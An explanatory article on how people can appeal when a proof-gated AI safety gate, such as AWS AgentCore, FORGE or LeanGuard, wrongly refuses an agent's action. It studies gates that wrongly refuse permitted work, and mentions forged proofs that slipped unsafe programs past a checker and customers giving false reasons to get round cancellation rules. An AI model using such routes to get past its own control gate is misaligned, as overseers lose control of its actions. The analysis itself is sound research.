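# Contestability and appeal when a verified AI constraint blocks an action

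## What it means to be refused by a proof-gated AI system

A proof-gated AI system takes an action only after a separate component, the gate, establishes that the action satisfies a formal specification, which states in logic or mathematics which actions or outcomes are acceptable. The gate uses proof or a verified decision procedure (a checking program that someone has proved correct), and it blocks whatever it cannot clear. This design is attractive because nobody can predict everything a large AI model will do, while a small checker is easier to inspect and trust. However, the gate will sometimes block something a person should have had, such as a refund, a work assignment or a treatment. Contestability is the degree to which people affected by a refusal can challenge it with someone who has the power to correct it.

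### The three parts of a guaranteed-safe system

Much of the vocabulary dates from May 2024, when the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A specification sets out which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The paper traces this three-part split to a problem-solving program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961.

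The appendix gives the formal version. A policy π is the AI system's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier returns a set of numbers as its estimate of that value. The system passes if the whole set lies within a permitted range. Suppose ψ is the probability that someone is harmed, and the operator tolerates anything below 1 in 10,000. A verifier that can only narrow the value to between 0 and 1 in 100 must fail the system, even if the true probability is zero.

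That definition concerns a whole policy, which engineers might verify once, before release. A gate that checks each action as it comes can refuse single requests. David Dalrymple, who then directed a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, also described such a gate in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). Before every action, the verifier must certify that a backup controller could very probably still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If certification fails or runs out of time, the backup controller takes over.

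### One request, from the customer to the refusal

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells the nearest commercial equivalent, a gate for AI agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how the gate works, using rules for an online shop. One rule permits refunds under $500, and another forbids any refund more than 90 days after the order date.

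Suppose a customer asks the shop's AI agent for a $450 refund. The agent's language model cannot pay anyone directly, so it proposes a call to the refund tool with an amount and an order date. The gate intercepts the call and checks it against the rules. The amount is within the limit, but the order is 95 days old, and a rule forbids refunds on orders that old. A rule that forbids always overrides a rule that permits, so the call never reaches the refund tool.

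The 95-day figure depends on the order date, which in the printed rule is an argument of the tool call. AWS points out that the language model supplies these arguments, while some other inputs, such as the customer's loyalty tier, come from a login token that the model cannot alter. If the model misreads the customer's message, the gate applies the rule correctly to the wrong date, and will do so again whenever it receives that date.

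AgentCore is only partly proof-gated. AWS applies mathematical analysis when an administrator writes the rules or attaches them to the gate. After that, each call gets a quick deterministic evaluation with no new proof. If the rules would always deny a tool, the gate also hides it from the agent. That is sensible security, but it means a customer may deal with an agent that has no refund tool, leaving no blocked call for anyone to review.

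### What a refusal establishes

According to AWS, this gate refuses an action either because a rule forbids it or because no rule permits it. In a system that demands a proof, a missing proof plays the same role as a missing permission. The person refused needs to know which kind of refusal they received, because the first is a finding that the rules forbid the request, while a missing proof may only reflect a gap in the rules or a checker that stopped without reaching an answer.

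A second AWS product separates these outcomes more finely, though it checks a chatbot's answers rather than an agent's actions. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the checker returns INVALID when the rules contradict a claim. It returns SATISFIABLE when the claim would be true under some conditions and false under others, TOO_COMPLEX when the input exceeds its capacity, and TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS when the language models that turn the text into logic disagree about its meaning. Of these four, only INVALID indicates a broken rule, but an application that blocked every result except VALID would give the person the same refusal in all four cases.

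A refusal also does not show that the action would have done harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. One of their examples requires that the AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world, a condition many harmless and useful systems would fail. Specification writers may choose this kind of caution deliberately, and even without it, a sound gate in a rich enough setting must refuse some acceptable actions. Many refusals will still be right. A refusal is wrongful, as the term is used here, when whoever wrote the underlying rule, or a competent reviewer, would have permitted the action.

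### Five grounds of challenge

A person who thinks a refusal wrongful may be alleging any of five errors, each of which could have cost the customer the $450:

- The facts are wrong: the customer ordered 80 days ago, and the agent passed on a date 95 days back.
- The world model is wrong: the system estimates delivery dates by assuming that parcels arrive within a week, and a strike held this one up for a month.
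- The specification is wrong: the shop's written policy counts 90 days from delivery, and the formal rule counts them from the order.
- The proof search fell short: the refund complied, but the order involved so many part-payments that the checker ran out of time.
- The underlying rule is wrong: the formal rule matches the written policy exactly, and the policy makes no allowance for a customer who spent those 90 days in hospital.

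The grounds call for different evidence and different people. A clerk with a delivery note can correct a date. A failed proof search may need only more computing time or a better prover. An error in the specification requires someone to compare the formal rule with the text behind it. AWS's answer checker can help with this by producing a report that splits the source document into numbered statements and links every rule to the statements that support it, so a subject expert who cannot read logic can still check the match. That comparison doesn't help the customer who was in hospital, who objects to the policy itself and needs to appeal to someone who can change it.

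Software can find some specification errors before they harm anyone. In an example from AWS, a rule's author wrote "and" instead of "or", so the rule permits refunds only to customers who are in both the gold and platinum tiers. No customer is in both, and the analysis detects that the rule can never permit anything. But a rule that counts 90 days from the wrong event is consistent, so the analysis does not flag it, and the first person to notice the error may well be a customer who has been refused a refund. Showing that customer a correct proof that the rule forbids the refund would settle any complaint about the proof search, but not the other four complaints.

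### Appeal, override and specification revision

An appeal is a request that someone review a refusal and, if it was wrong, reverse it for the person concerned. The customer who writes to the shop with a delivery note is appealing. An override is permission for one action to run even though the gate refuses it. A manager who then pays out the $450 by hand is overriding the gate. A specification revision changes the specification, and so the verdict in future cases. If the shop makes the 90 days run from delivery, it has revised the specification.

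Appeals, overrides and rule revisions often happen separately. An appeal that corrects a wrong date requires neither an override nor a revision, because the gate will clear the request once it has the right date. A manager may override a refusal in an emergency without deciding whether the gate was wrong. An override leaves the formal rule in place, so the gate will also refuse the next customer with a late parcel. Revising the rule prevents that later refusal, but it doesn't help people already refused unless someone reopens their cases.

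Revision is also the only one of the three remedies that changes outcomes for people outside the dispute, sometimes in a direction the editor did not expect. In an AWS example, an editor adds a condition to a discount rule's exception for limited-edition products. The rule looks stricter, but the exception now covers fewer orders, so the gate allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that it used to block. The AWS analysis tool compares the old and new rules and reports the change as "more permissive".

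An appeal depends on a denial record, which stores the request, the facts used, the rules that failed and the version of the specification. The version is easy to overlook. In AWS's answer checker, developers can edit a draft policy while a numbered version stays in service, so the rule shown during an appeal may not be the one that produced the refusal. However, the checker's INVALID findings include the contradicting rules and their policy version, which is much of what a reviewer would need.

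### People who never made the request

In the refund case, the customer both makes the request and bears the consequences of the refusal. An affected person is anyone who bears those consequences, and often that will be someone other than the requester. Dalrymple considered several applications for a gatekeeper, including electricity grids and the control of medical devices. If a gate blocks a grid controller's plan for dispatching power, the operator can see the refusal, but a household that loses power as a result has no denial record and may not know that a gate exists.

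When an action is refused in Dalrymple's arrangement, a backup controller steers towards a safe state instead. It does not try to achieve anything else, so the purpose of the original action goes unmet.

An example specification in the same 2024 thesis makes the position of these third parties worse than it needs to be. It sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that someone suffers harm under the AI controller that they would not have suffered had the AI done nothing. If the gate refuses an action and the AI does nothing, the formula therefore counts no harm, however badly the household fares. The specification is only an illustration, and an author could write one that also counts losses from inaction. But someone has to think of including those losses, and the people with the most reason to do so are those whom a refusal would harm.

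### Why an explanation is not a means of contest

A formal gate can give more precise reasons for its decisions than most human officials do. When AWS's answer checker returns SATISFIABLE, it also supplies one scenario in which the claim holds and another in which it fails, and the contrast shows which condition is missing. However, these findings go to the developer's application, and AWS recommends technical responses: rewriting the answer, blocking it, or asking the user for clarification.

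If the shop passed on the whole finding, the customer would learn that a 90-day rule had failed on a date 95 days back, and could see at once that the date was wrong. To contest the refusal, the customer would also need somewhere to send the delivery note, a reviewer with the authority to act on it, and some assurance of a reply. Reasons help a person choose between the five grounds, and an appeal without them is largely guesswork, but they are not a remedy on their own.

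Dalrymple and colleagues expect outsiders to challenge these systems. Developers would have to state the assumptions behind a safety claim, and regulators and society at large could then dispute any they found unacceptable. This oversight applies to the specification as a whole, but the paper sets out no procedure for a person to get an individual refusal reversed.

### ARIA's programme and its change of course

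ARIA backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme's 2024 thesis proposed building a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed specifications. The plan included a "sociotechnical gate", a set of processes for varied groups of stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risk and decide whether each new deployment should go ahead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals issued that October, offered £3.4 million for work on such deliberation and on how society could govern the resulting systems. Its topics included accountability and explanation. Most of this concerns decisions made before anyone makes a request.

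In November 2025 ARIA stopped the programme's £18 million strand to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had beaten expectations for a year and that many of the needed capabilities would probably arrive without a dedicated team. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and published version 2.0 of the thesis in May 2026. According to *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moved the £18 million into general tools for modelling and verification, judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. A separate ARIA funding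 page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, invites proposals on a rolling basis for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

Version 2.0 raises the subject of appeals more directly than its predecessor. Under the heading "Stewardship", Ammann asks what institutional mechanisms can sustain "accountability, auditability, contestability and ultimately legitimacy" once the technology is in use. The thesis leaves the question open but gives a reason to expect it to become more pressing. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, trust comes to rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them. If so, fewer appeals should concern a proof that the checker failed to find, and more should concern what somebody included in or left out of the specifications and assumptions.

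### Appeal routes in deployed systems

No deployed proof-gated system is known to offer affected people a public appeal route. The evidence is narrow because it comes only from AWS's own material on two products, the AgentCore gate and an answer checker, neither of which proves each action compliant before it runs. AWS released the gate for general use in March 2026, and *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) lists thirteen regions that offer it. When the analysis finds a faulty rule, the rule's author receives a description of the fault. AWS's material mentions no channel for the affected customer. A shop that uses the gate may have its own complaints desk, but the shop would decide whether staff there could see the denial record or get a rule changed.

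## Why a sound gate must refuse some acceptable actions

Some wrongful refusals come from mistakes, such as a misread date or a badly drafted rule, but others would occur even if nobody made a mistake. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves this for a sound gate that decides from the code whether a program written by an AI assistant may run. Even with an exact specification, access to every line of code and unlimited time, the gate cannot clear some programs that would never violate the specification.

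### Certificates and rulebooks

The theorem covers gates that need evidence for every verdict. A certificate is a finite piece of evidence that a program fits a rule. A checkable rulebook is a finite set of rules with a checking procedure that always stops, on any certificate. The rulebook covers a program if some certificate for that program passes the check. For example, the certificate that a program performs a forbidden act can be a number of steps, and the checker runs the program for that many steps to test whether the act occurs. The search for a certificate may still never end.

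A rulebook of permitted programs is sound if it covers nothing forbidden, and complete if it covers everything permitted. People who rely on the gate for protection need the rulebook to be sound, but those who get refused have more reason to care about completeness, because the gate cannot clear a compliant program that the rulebook leaves out.

### The program that solves a puzzle first

No sound rulebook can cover every safe program. For any computation, someone can write a program that carries it out and then performs the forbidden act if the computation finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. If a sound rulebook covered every safe program, anyone could find out whether the computation ends by running it while trying certificates for the program one after another, since either the computation would finish or a certificate would turn up. But Alan Turing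 proved in the 1930s that no procedure can answer that question for every computation, so no such rulebook exists.

Pérez-Acle takes this construction from a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues and adds an example. A program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden act if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes every test of limited length, but no gate can certify it because the conjecture is unproved.

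A gate that watches a program run will eventually catch any violation of a prohibition, but it can't confirm compliance, because an uneventful run proves nothing about the next step. Pérez-Acle also considers confidentiality (the program must publish the same output whatever a secret's value) and response (it must eventually answer every input). For these two, no checkable set of rules covers exactly the compliant programs or exactly the violating ones.

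Adding rules does not enable a sound rulebook to certify every harmless program. For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle builds a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would act and the rulebook would be unsound. So no certificate exists, the search never ends, and the program is harmless. The program is about as long, in bits, as the rulebook's checking procedure. After a successful appeal, an operator could add the program as a special case, but the enlarged rulebook would then omit another harmless program, so no series of appeals will make the rulebook complete.

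### The cost of a time limit

If a program may run for only T steps, the gate can settle every case by running the program for T steps. A checker that answers well before the limit will be wrong about some programs, because a program can call the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict. Pérez-Acle tested such programs against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole run was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the run and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden operation.

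A check that is always right therefore cannot, in the worst case, be much faster than a trial run in a sandbox. A faster check must sometimes err or abstain. A sound gate abstains, and the person waiting for approval experiences this as a refusal.

### What a gate can still guarantee

A gate can be useful without classifying every program. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the set P of programs that the gate may admit from a set O within it that the gate must admit. The set A of programs it actually admits must then include all of O and nothing outside P (O ⊆ A ⊆ P). According to the admission theorem, a gate that always gives a verdict can do this exactly when some such A is decidable, meaning that a procedure can always determine membership in finite time. A gate that may leave requests pending needs only an A whose members it can eventually confirm. If O includes every safe program, the original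 impossibility result applies again.

Much then depends on who draws up O, the set of actions the gate must admit. A gate can fully meet this guarantee and still wrongfully refuse an action because nobody included it in O. An appellant who can show that the action belongs in O has a stronger case than one who can show only that it was harmless.

### How often the obstruction arises

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested each by running it for a limited number of steps. About 1.6% were unsafe. At the longest length, a test of eight steps wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe programs, and a test of 16 steps passed 2.9%. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction always arises for programs written to defeat the gate but seldom for random ones.

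Those errors let unsafe programs through. Under the confidentiality requirement, the tests of 64 steps or more also wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on length. Longer tests did not prevent these refusals. In the cases Pérez-Acle analysed, both runs published the same endless output at different speeds, so one was always ahead when the test compared them.

A time-limited test is not a sound gate, but a separate experiment comes closer to one. It tested all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions, using methods that gave a verdict only on finite evidence. These methods were never wrong. They certified 98.2% of the programs for safety, but only 42.6% for confidentiality among those whose true confidentiality status Pérez-Acle could establish. A gate that blocked the uncertified programs in this second group would stop more than half of the group,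 whether or not they leaked anything.

Crude rules can refuse an even larger share of safe programs. Pérez-Acle also classified small machines with a fixed number of states, which can always be judged correctly. A rule that admitted only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere accepted 71.9% of the safe three-state machines and 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. These figures don't measure the code that AI agents write, since random instructions are a poor model of it. But they suggest that an honest applicant is more likely to be refused because of a crude rule than because of the theorem.

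### Answering a refusal with a proof

Certificates can be hard to find and easy to check, so a gate can leave the applicant to find one. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed this approach, called proof-carrying code, for programs that run inside an operating system's kernel, its privileged core. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and a programmer submits each program with a formal proof that the program complies.

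In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, the program's author and the host both derive the same logical formula from the program, and a proof of that formula shows that the program obeys the policy. The author has to find the proof, while the host only checks it. The host need not trust the author, because tampering with the code or the proof either makes the check fail or leaves a program that is still safe. The hard part is usually finding loop invariants, statements that stay true on every pass through a loop. Necula notes that an author can make the proof easier by adding run-time checks to the code. Similarly, someone appealing a blocked action could resubmit a slightly more cautious version of it.

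A proposed change to Linux comes close to an appeal by proof. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel after a verifier has checked them, but the verifier rejects some safe ones. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes twice into an 800-byte buffer. The second write starts where the first ends and uses at most the remaining space, so it never passes byte 800. But the verifier tracks the second write's starting point and length separately. Each could be anything up to 800, so the verifier calculates that the write could reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

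Sun (2025), in *bpf*, proposed to the kernel's developers a scheme in which the kernel responds to such a failure by writing out the exact condition it could not establish. Software on the applicant's side looks for a proof of that condition, which the kernel checks before continuing. The proof for the buffer takes 33 steps and 852 bytes. In Sun's tests, 403 of 512 previously rejected programs passed once they had proofs, while 109 stayed blocked. Even the largest proofs, at 8.4 megabytes, took under about three seconds to check. The applicant learns precisely what would reverse the refusal, and nobody has to override the gate or revise the specification. However, only privileged users can use the procedure in Sun's patches.

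Accepting proofs from strangers also exposes the checker to attack. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker from Sun's framework and showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs accepted. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof of soundness. Keel also accepted 16 valid proofs that the older checker had rejected, so an appellant with a correct proof can lose because of a fault in the checker.

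### Proving that one has permission

*Proof-carrying authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) applied the same division of labour to access rights, a technique later called proof-carrying authorization. Its logic can express very general policies but has no decision procedure (a method that settles every question). Checking a proof is still simple, so users must submit proofs with their requests.

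Bauer, Schneider and Felten built a working version, which *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web* (2002) illustrates with a student, Alice. Her professor has posted exam answers that only students on the course may read, and only after 8 p.m. When Alice requests the page at 9 p.m., the server replies with a statement she must prove. Her software cannot prove it yet, so it gets the rule for who may read the page from the server, then a signed certificate of her enrolment from the registrar. It builds the proof without showing Alice any logic and repeats the request, and the server checks the proof and sends the page. The researchers also restricted the rules their software reasons with, so that it finds a proof whenever one exists.

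Alice at first lacked evidence that only the registrar could supply. Sometimes a person with authority can create the missing permission on the spot. Bauer's *Grey* describes a system at Carnegie Mellon University that about 30 people used daily to open office doors and log in to computers. Its users could change their own access policies in response to an attempt that would otherwise fail.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) extends the approach to AI agents. The contract specifies what must remain true of the system's state, and a tool call runs only if the agent proves that the call preserves it. In a shop that worked this way, the AI agent would write the proof for a refund. If the agent gave up, the customer would need another way to submit a proof.

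### Who could afford to supply one

Writing proofs has long been specialist work. The correctness proofs for the CompCert compiler have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post by the makers of Dafny, a language for verified programs. Even with automated tools, users often have to add logical annotations that most software developers have never learned to write. A customer disputing $450 could not hire someone to do this work.

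With AI, the skill needed to write a proof should soon matter less than access to the materials for many refusals. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make verification much cheaper, and pointed out that a model's invented proofs do no harm because the checker rejects them. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) reported that off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 27% of tasks in the language Lean and 82% in Dafny. AI provers have become far stronger in the year since.

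Those materials are the formal specification, the facts the gate used, the condition it could not establish, and a channel that accepts proofs. An operator may have reasons to withhold some of them. For example, the server that Bauer and colleagues built reveals the rules for a file only to someone who has already proved a right to enter the folder that contains it. A household that loses power because a gate blocked a grid controller's plan is in an even worse position, since it made no request to which it could attach a proof.

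An applicant also needs to know when to stop looking for a proof. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype that can distinguish a concrete counterexample from a missing invariant or reasoning the tool does not support. A missing invariant is a reason to keep trying, but a genuine counterexample means that no sound checker will accept a proof, so the applicant must turn to one of the other grounds of challenge.

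### Where the theorem does not apply

Pérez-Acle gives three conditions for the impossibility result. The agent must submit code in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time. The rule must concern what the program visibly does rather than how its code is written. Every verdict must rest on evidence that a machine can check. An agent that writes and runs its own scripts may well meet all three conditions.

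Undecidability does not affect the refund request, since the gate only compares an amount and a date with fixed limits. Evaluation in restricted policy languages such as Datalog always ends with a verdict, so undecidability cannot explain a wrongful refusal there either. If the shop's gate refuses a refund because the order is 95 days old, no proof will help the customer, who has to challenge the date, the formal rule or the policy behind it.

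## A refused airline cancellation under two formal policy checkers

Many customer-service rules are like the refund rule in that a checker can always settle them, so a dispute is about either the facts or the rules themselves. Two research systems enforce such rules on AI agents, and their papers give enough detail to follow one refusal from start to finish. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which uses rules written in Datalog, a language of if-then statements over facts. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents LeanGuard, which uses rules written in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

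Both teams tested their systems on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company, each with a written policy. The airline's policy includes two warnings that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules, according to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026). Without a gate, only the agent's reading of the policy can prevent a forbidden cancellation.

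### The passenger and the rule

Suppose a passenger has an economy ticket with travel insurance. Four days after booking, a member of her family dies, and she asks the airline's agent to cancel the trip. She has not flown any part of it, and the airline still plans to operate the flight.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) quotes the airline's cancellation clause, which requires only one of four conditions: the passenger booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is for business class, or the passenger has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. Under another sentence of the policy, quoted in *PolicyBank* (2026), the insurance gives a full refund for "health or weather reasons", which, read literally, do not include a death in the family.

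### How FORGE reaches the denial

FORGE records the agent's messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE pauses the action, gathers the relevant facts and derives everything that follows from them under the rules. If the result includes a denial, FORGE blocks the action, even if another rule allows it. If the rules neither allow nor deny the action, FORGE applies a default set by the operator.

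For a proposed action a on reservation r, the cancellation rule amounts to this:

Deny(a) ← Cancel(a, r) ∧ Retrieved(r) ∧ ¬Allowed(r)

Allowed(r) ← Within24h(r) ∨ AirlineCancelled(r) ∨ Business(r) ∨ (Insured(r) ∧ CoveredReason(r))

The passenger's request then fails in five steps:

1. The agent looks up the reservation, which makes Retrieved(r) true, and proposes to cancel it.
2. The booking is four days old, the flight is still due to operate and the cabin is economy, so the first three conditions fail.
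3. The passenger is insured, but the reason she gave is neither health nor weather, so the fourth condition fails too.
4. Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false. It cannot derive Allowed(r), so ¬Allowed(r) is true.
5. Every condition for Deny(a) now holds, and FORGE blocks the cancellation.

A rule formally forbade the action, but in substance FORGE found no permission for it. The difference matters on appeal because a missing fact can produce the same denial as an unfavourable one. If FORGE had missed the passenger's reason in the conversation, CoveredReason(r) would also have been false.

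### How LeanGuard reaches the denial

A LeanGuard policy contains three kinds of rule. A permit authorises a class of actions, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks an action. LeanGuard allows a call exactly when at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable forbid holds and the evaluation produces no errors.

The airline policy has 14 rules, none of them a forbid rule. A single permit covers the agent's tools, so the passenger's request passes that stage. The request must also satisfy requirements on matters such as her identity, her ownership of the reservation and her confirmation of the cancellation. Even if it satisfies those, it still has to satisfy airline.cancel, the requirement that deals with eligibility. If airline.cancel follows the written policy, it is false for the same reasons as in FORGE, and one false requirement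 is enough to deny the request.

LeanGuard treats missing data differently. If a rule needs a fact that is absent or malformed, LeanGuard still denies the call, but it records an evaluation error rather than a false requirement. A reviewer could then see whether the system had checked the passenger's reason and found that it didn't meet the requirement, or had never received it.

### What each system guarantees

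FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it, assuming that every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect and that the facts given to the policy describe events accurately. Palumbo and colleagues treat the correctness of the policy as a separate task. They rely on an existing Datalog engine, Soufflé, and present no machine-checked proof of the engine, so FORGE is nearly, but not fully, proof-gated.

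LeanGuard does qualify, because its gate is a verified decision procedure. Sankar and colleagues defined the policy language's meaning independently in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "the agent read this reservation before changing it". They proved that the gate's decision matches that meaning for every possible history. Lean checks these proofs when somebody builds the policy. When the passenger asks to cancel, LeanGuard runs the decision procedure without a new proof.

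The main theorem is that if LeanGuard allows a call, the call satisfies the formal policy. The other half of the equivalence is more useful to a refused passenger. If LeanGuard denies a call, either the formal policy does not permit it on the recorded facts or the evaluation hit an error.

The guarantee still holds only if the facts are accurate and every consequential call must pass through the monitor. It also applies only to the formal policy, which leaves out any part of the written policy that a check on tool calls can't enforce. A language model helped draft the rules and people corrected them by hand, but the proofs would not reveal a clause that both had misread.

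### The denial record

Sankar and colleagues call LeanGuard's account of a refusal a decision record. It identifies the failed rules and includes any evaluation errors and the supporting evidence. Adding the request and the policy version would give a reviewer a complete denial record, which for this passenger might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Cancel reservation r |
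| Facts from the booking database | Economy; booked four days ago; insured; flight operating; no part flown |
| Fact from the conversation | Reason for cancelling: death in the family |
| Failed rule | Cancellation eligibility (airline.cancel) |
| Evaluation errors | None |
| Policy version | The version in force at the time of the request |

The policy version would matter more to an airline than it did in the experiments, where the policy never changed. LeanGuard also stores a fingerprint of the database state behind each decision. It keeps the facts recorded when an action was sent, so later tool output cannot replace them.

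Records like these make a refusal reproducible. When Sankar and colleagues replayed their τ²-bench logs, they reproduced all 7,720 admission decisions and used Lean to check each of the 1,613 policy denials as a theorem. An appeals clerk with the same tools could change one fact, such as the reason for cancelling, and see whether the verdict changed.

FORGE produces a denial trace or a feedback message. In Palumbo and colleagues' published examples, the message identifies the blocked action, gives a reason and usually suggests a next step. That is enough for an agent to try something else, but a reviewer would also need the facts behind the reason.

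### The five grounds applied to the cancellation

The passenger could first check the database entries, which are easy to verify with a booking confirmation or an insurance certificate. A false claim about these entries is unlikely to succeed. In one test described in SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a page from the project that hosts FORGE's code, a simulated customer says he booked that morning, but the database shows that the booking is 13 days old.

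The reason for cancelling is less secure, because FORGE takes it from what the customer says. Palumbo and colleagues describe customers who booked by accident and then claim a "change of plans" to get round the rule. A passenger who falsely says she was ill might likewise get a cancellation that an honest passenger would be refused. The refused passenger might also have a legitimate correction to make, for example if a doctor had told her not to travel after the death and the agent recorded only the death.

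The passenger has fewer grounds for challenging the world model, since neither gate predicts what will happen after a cancellation. She could still question how the system represents the present. Suppose the airline had withdrawn her flight an hour earlier, but the system treated every flight as operating until the database listed it as withdrawn. She would meet the second condition for cancelling, but the gate would treat that condition as unmet.

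The specification is easier to contest, because people who have worked with this policy disagree about what it means. In the first version of the benchmark, *τ-bench* (2024), the cancellation clause let an economy passenger cancel if she had insurance "and the condition is met", so whether she could cancel depends on how one reads the sentence about health and weather. *PolicyBank* reports that the benchmark's expected answers accept insured cancellations for a wider range of reasons, including family matters and job loss. It concludes that the agent should accept any reasonable explanation, which would make the denial a wrongful refusal.

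*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) examines the original benchmark and reaches a different conclusion. It classifies a cancellation that the benchmark expects, but that has no health or weather reason, as a policy violation. It therefore treats the answer key as wrong, whereas the other analysis treats the policy's wording as too narrow. Proofs about the gate cannot settle this disagreement, so the airline would have to clarify what it meant.

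An example in SASY's *Translate a Policy* abridges the airline policy. This version allows cancellation in any cabin except basic economy and lists bereavement among the serious events that insurance covers. The passenger would qualify under either provision. A gate could faithfully enforce either this text or the stricter one, and the choice of text would determine whether she could cancel.

Automatically translating written policies into rules can introduce new errors. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model do the translation, then checked each candidate rule for structural faults. They repaired or rejected 36.7% of the airline candidates and 13.2% of the retail ones. In one case, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that also blocked the two lookups this required, so no customer could have been authenticated.

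Other translation errors favour the customer. SASY tested ten automatic translations of the airline policy and found that nine did not make the right to cancel specific to one reservation. An agent that had looked up a customer's business-class booking could then cancel the same customer's basic-economy booking. Customers are unlikely to appeal against such errors, so a specification corrected only through appeals would keep them.

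Both gates settle every request, and more computing time would not change the answer, so the passenger has no grounds to challenge the proof search. But technical faults can still cause refusals. In the τ²-bench tests, LeanGuard stopped 72 calls because the connecting software mishandled the precision of prices.

The passenger may also contest the rule itself, accepting that the policy covers only health and weather but arguing that it should also cover a death in the family. For that, she needs to reach someone who can make an exception or change the rule. The agent's instructions, as quoted in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025), are to deny requests that break the policy and to transfer a customer to a human only when it cannot handle the request with its own actions. Since the agent can handle her request by denying it, these instructions give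 her no route to a person.

### What the denial counts show

Palumbo and colleagues ran three language models on every airline and retail task, four times each. FORGE denied 93 calls in 68 of the 600 airline trials, and 153 calls in 131 of the 1,368 retail trials. Cancellation eligibility accounted for 42 of the airline denials. Among trials with a denial, 52 of 68 airline trials (76.5%) and 108 of 131 retail trials (82.4%) still succeeded.

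Success in the benchmark depends mainly on the final state of the database and, for the airline, on whether the agent communicated the required facts. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), 24 of the 50 airline tasks call for a refusal, so a trial can count as a success when FORGE blocks a forbidden cancellation and the customer doesn't get what they asked for. The 16 airline trials and 23 retail trials that failed after a denial were not necessarily wrongful refusals, since an agent can fail for many other reasons.

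A comparison with unguarded agents is more informative. In the airline tests, 33 combinations of task and model had at least one denial. Agents succeeded on those combinations 38.6% of the time without FORGE and 69.7% with it. This suggests that most of the denials prevented mistakes, though FORGE could still have wrongly refused a few customers.

Measuring wrongful refusals directly requires comparing the blocked calls with calls that should have gone through. Yu and colleagues came closer to this by replaying their rules over successful runs of an unguarded agent. One rule from their development work would have blocked 95.9% of the relevant calls in those runs. The worst rule in their final tests blocked five of six calls to one tool, mostly because an earlier call had used up the customer's confirmation. That rate did not trigger their automatic warning, which was set at 90%.

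*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports, more reassuringly, that its airline gate, with 16 automatically compiled rules, blocked none of the 49 database changes in the benchmark's reference solutions. But the gate checked those changes against the database, so the result provides little evidence about refusals that depend on a customer's stated reason.

Any errors in the benchmark also affect both methods. A Princeton leaderboard page, *Benchmark*, reports grading or specification problems in nearly half of the airline tasks in the original version. If the answer key is wrong about the policy, a replay can count a correct refusal as wrongful or a wrongful refusal as correct.

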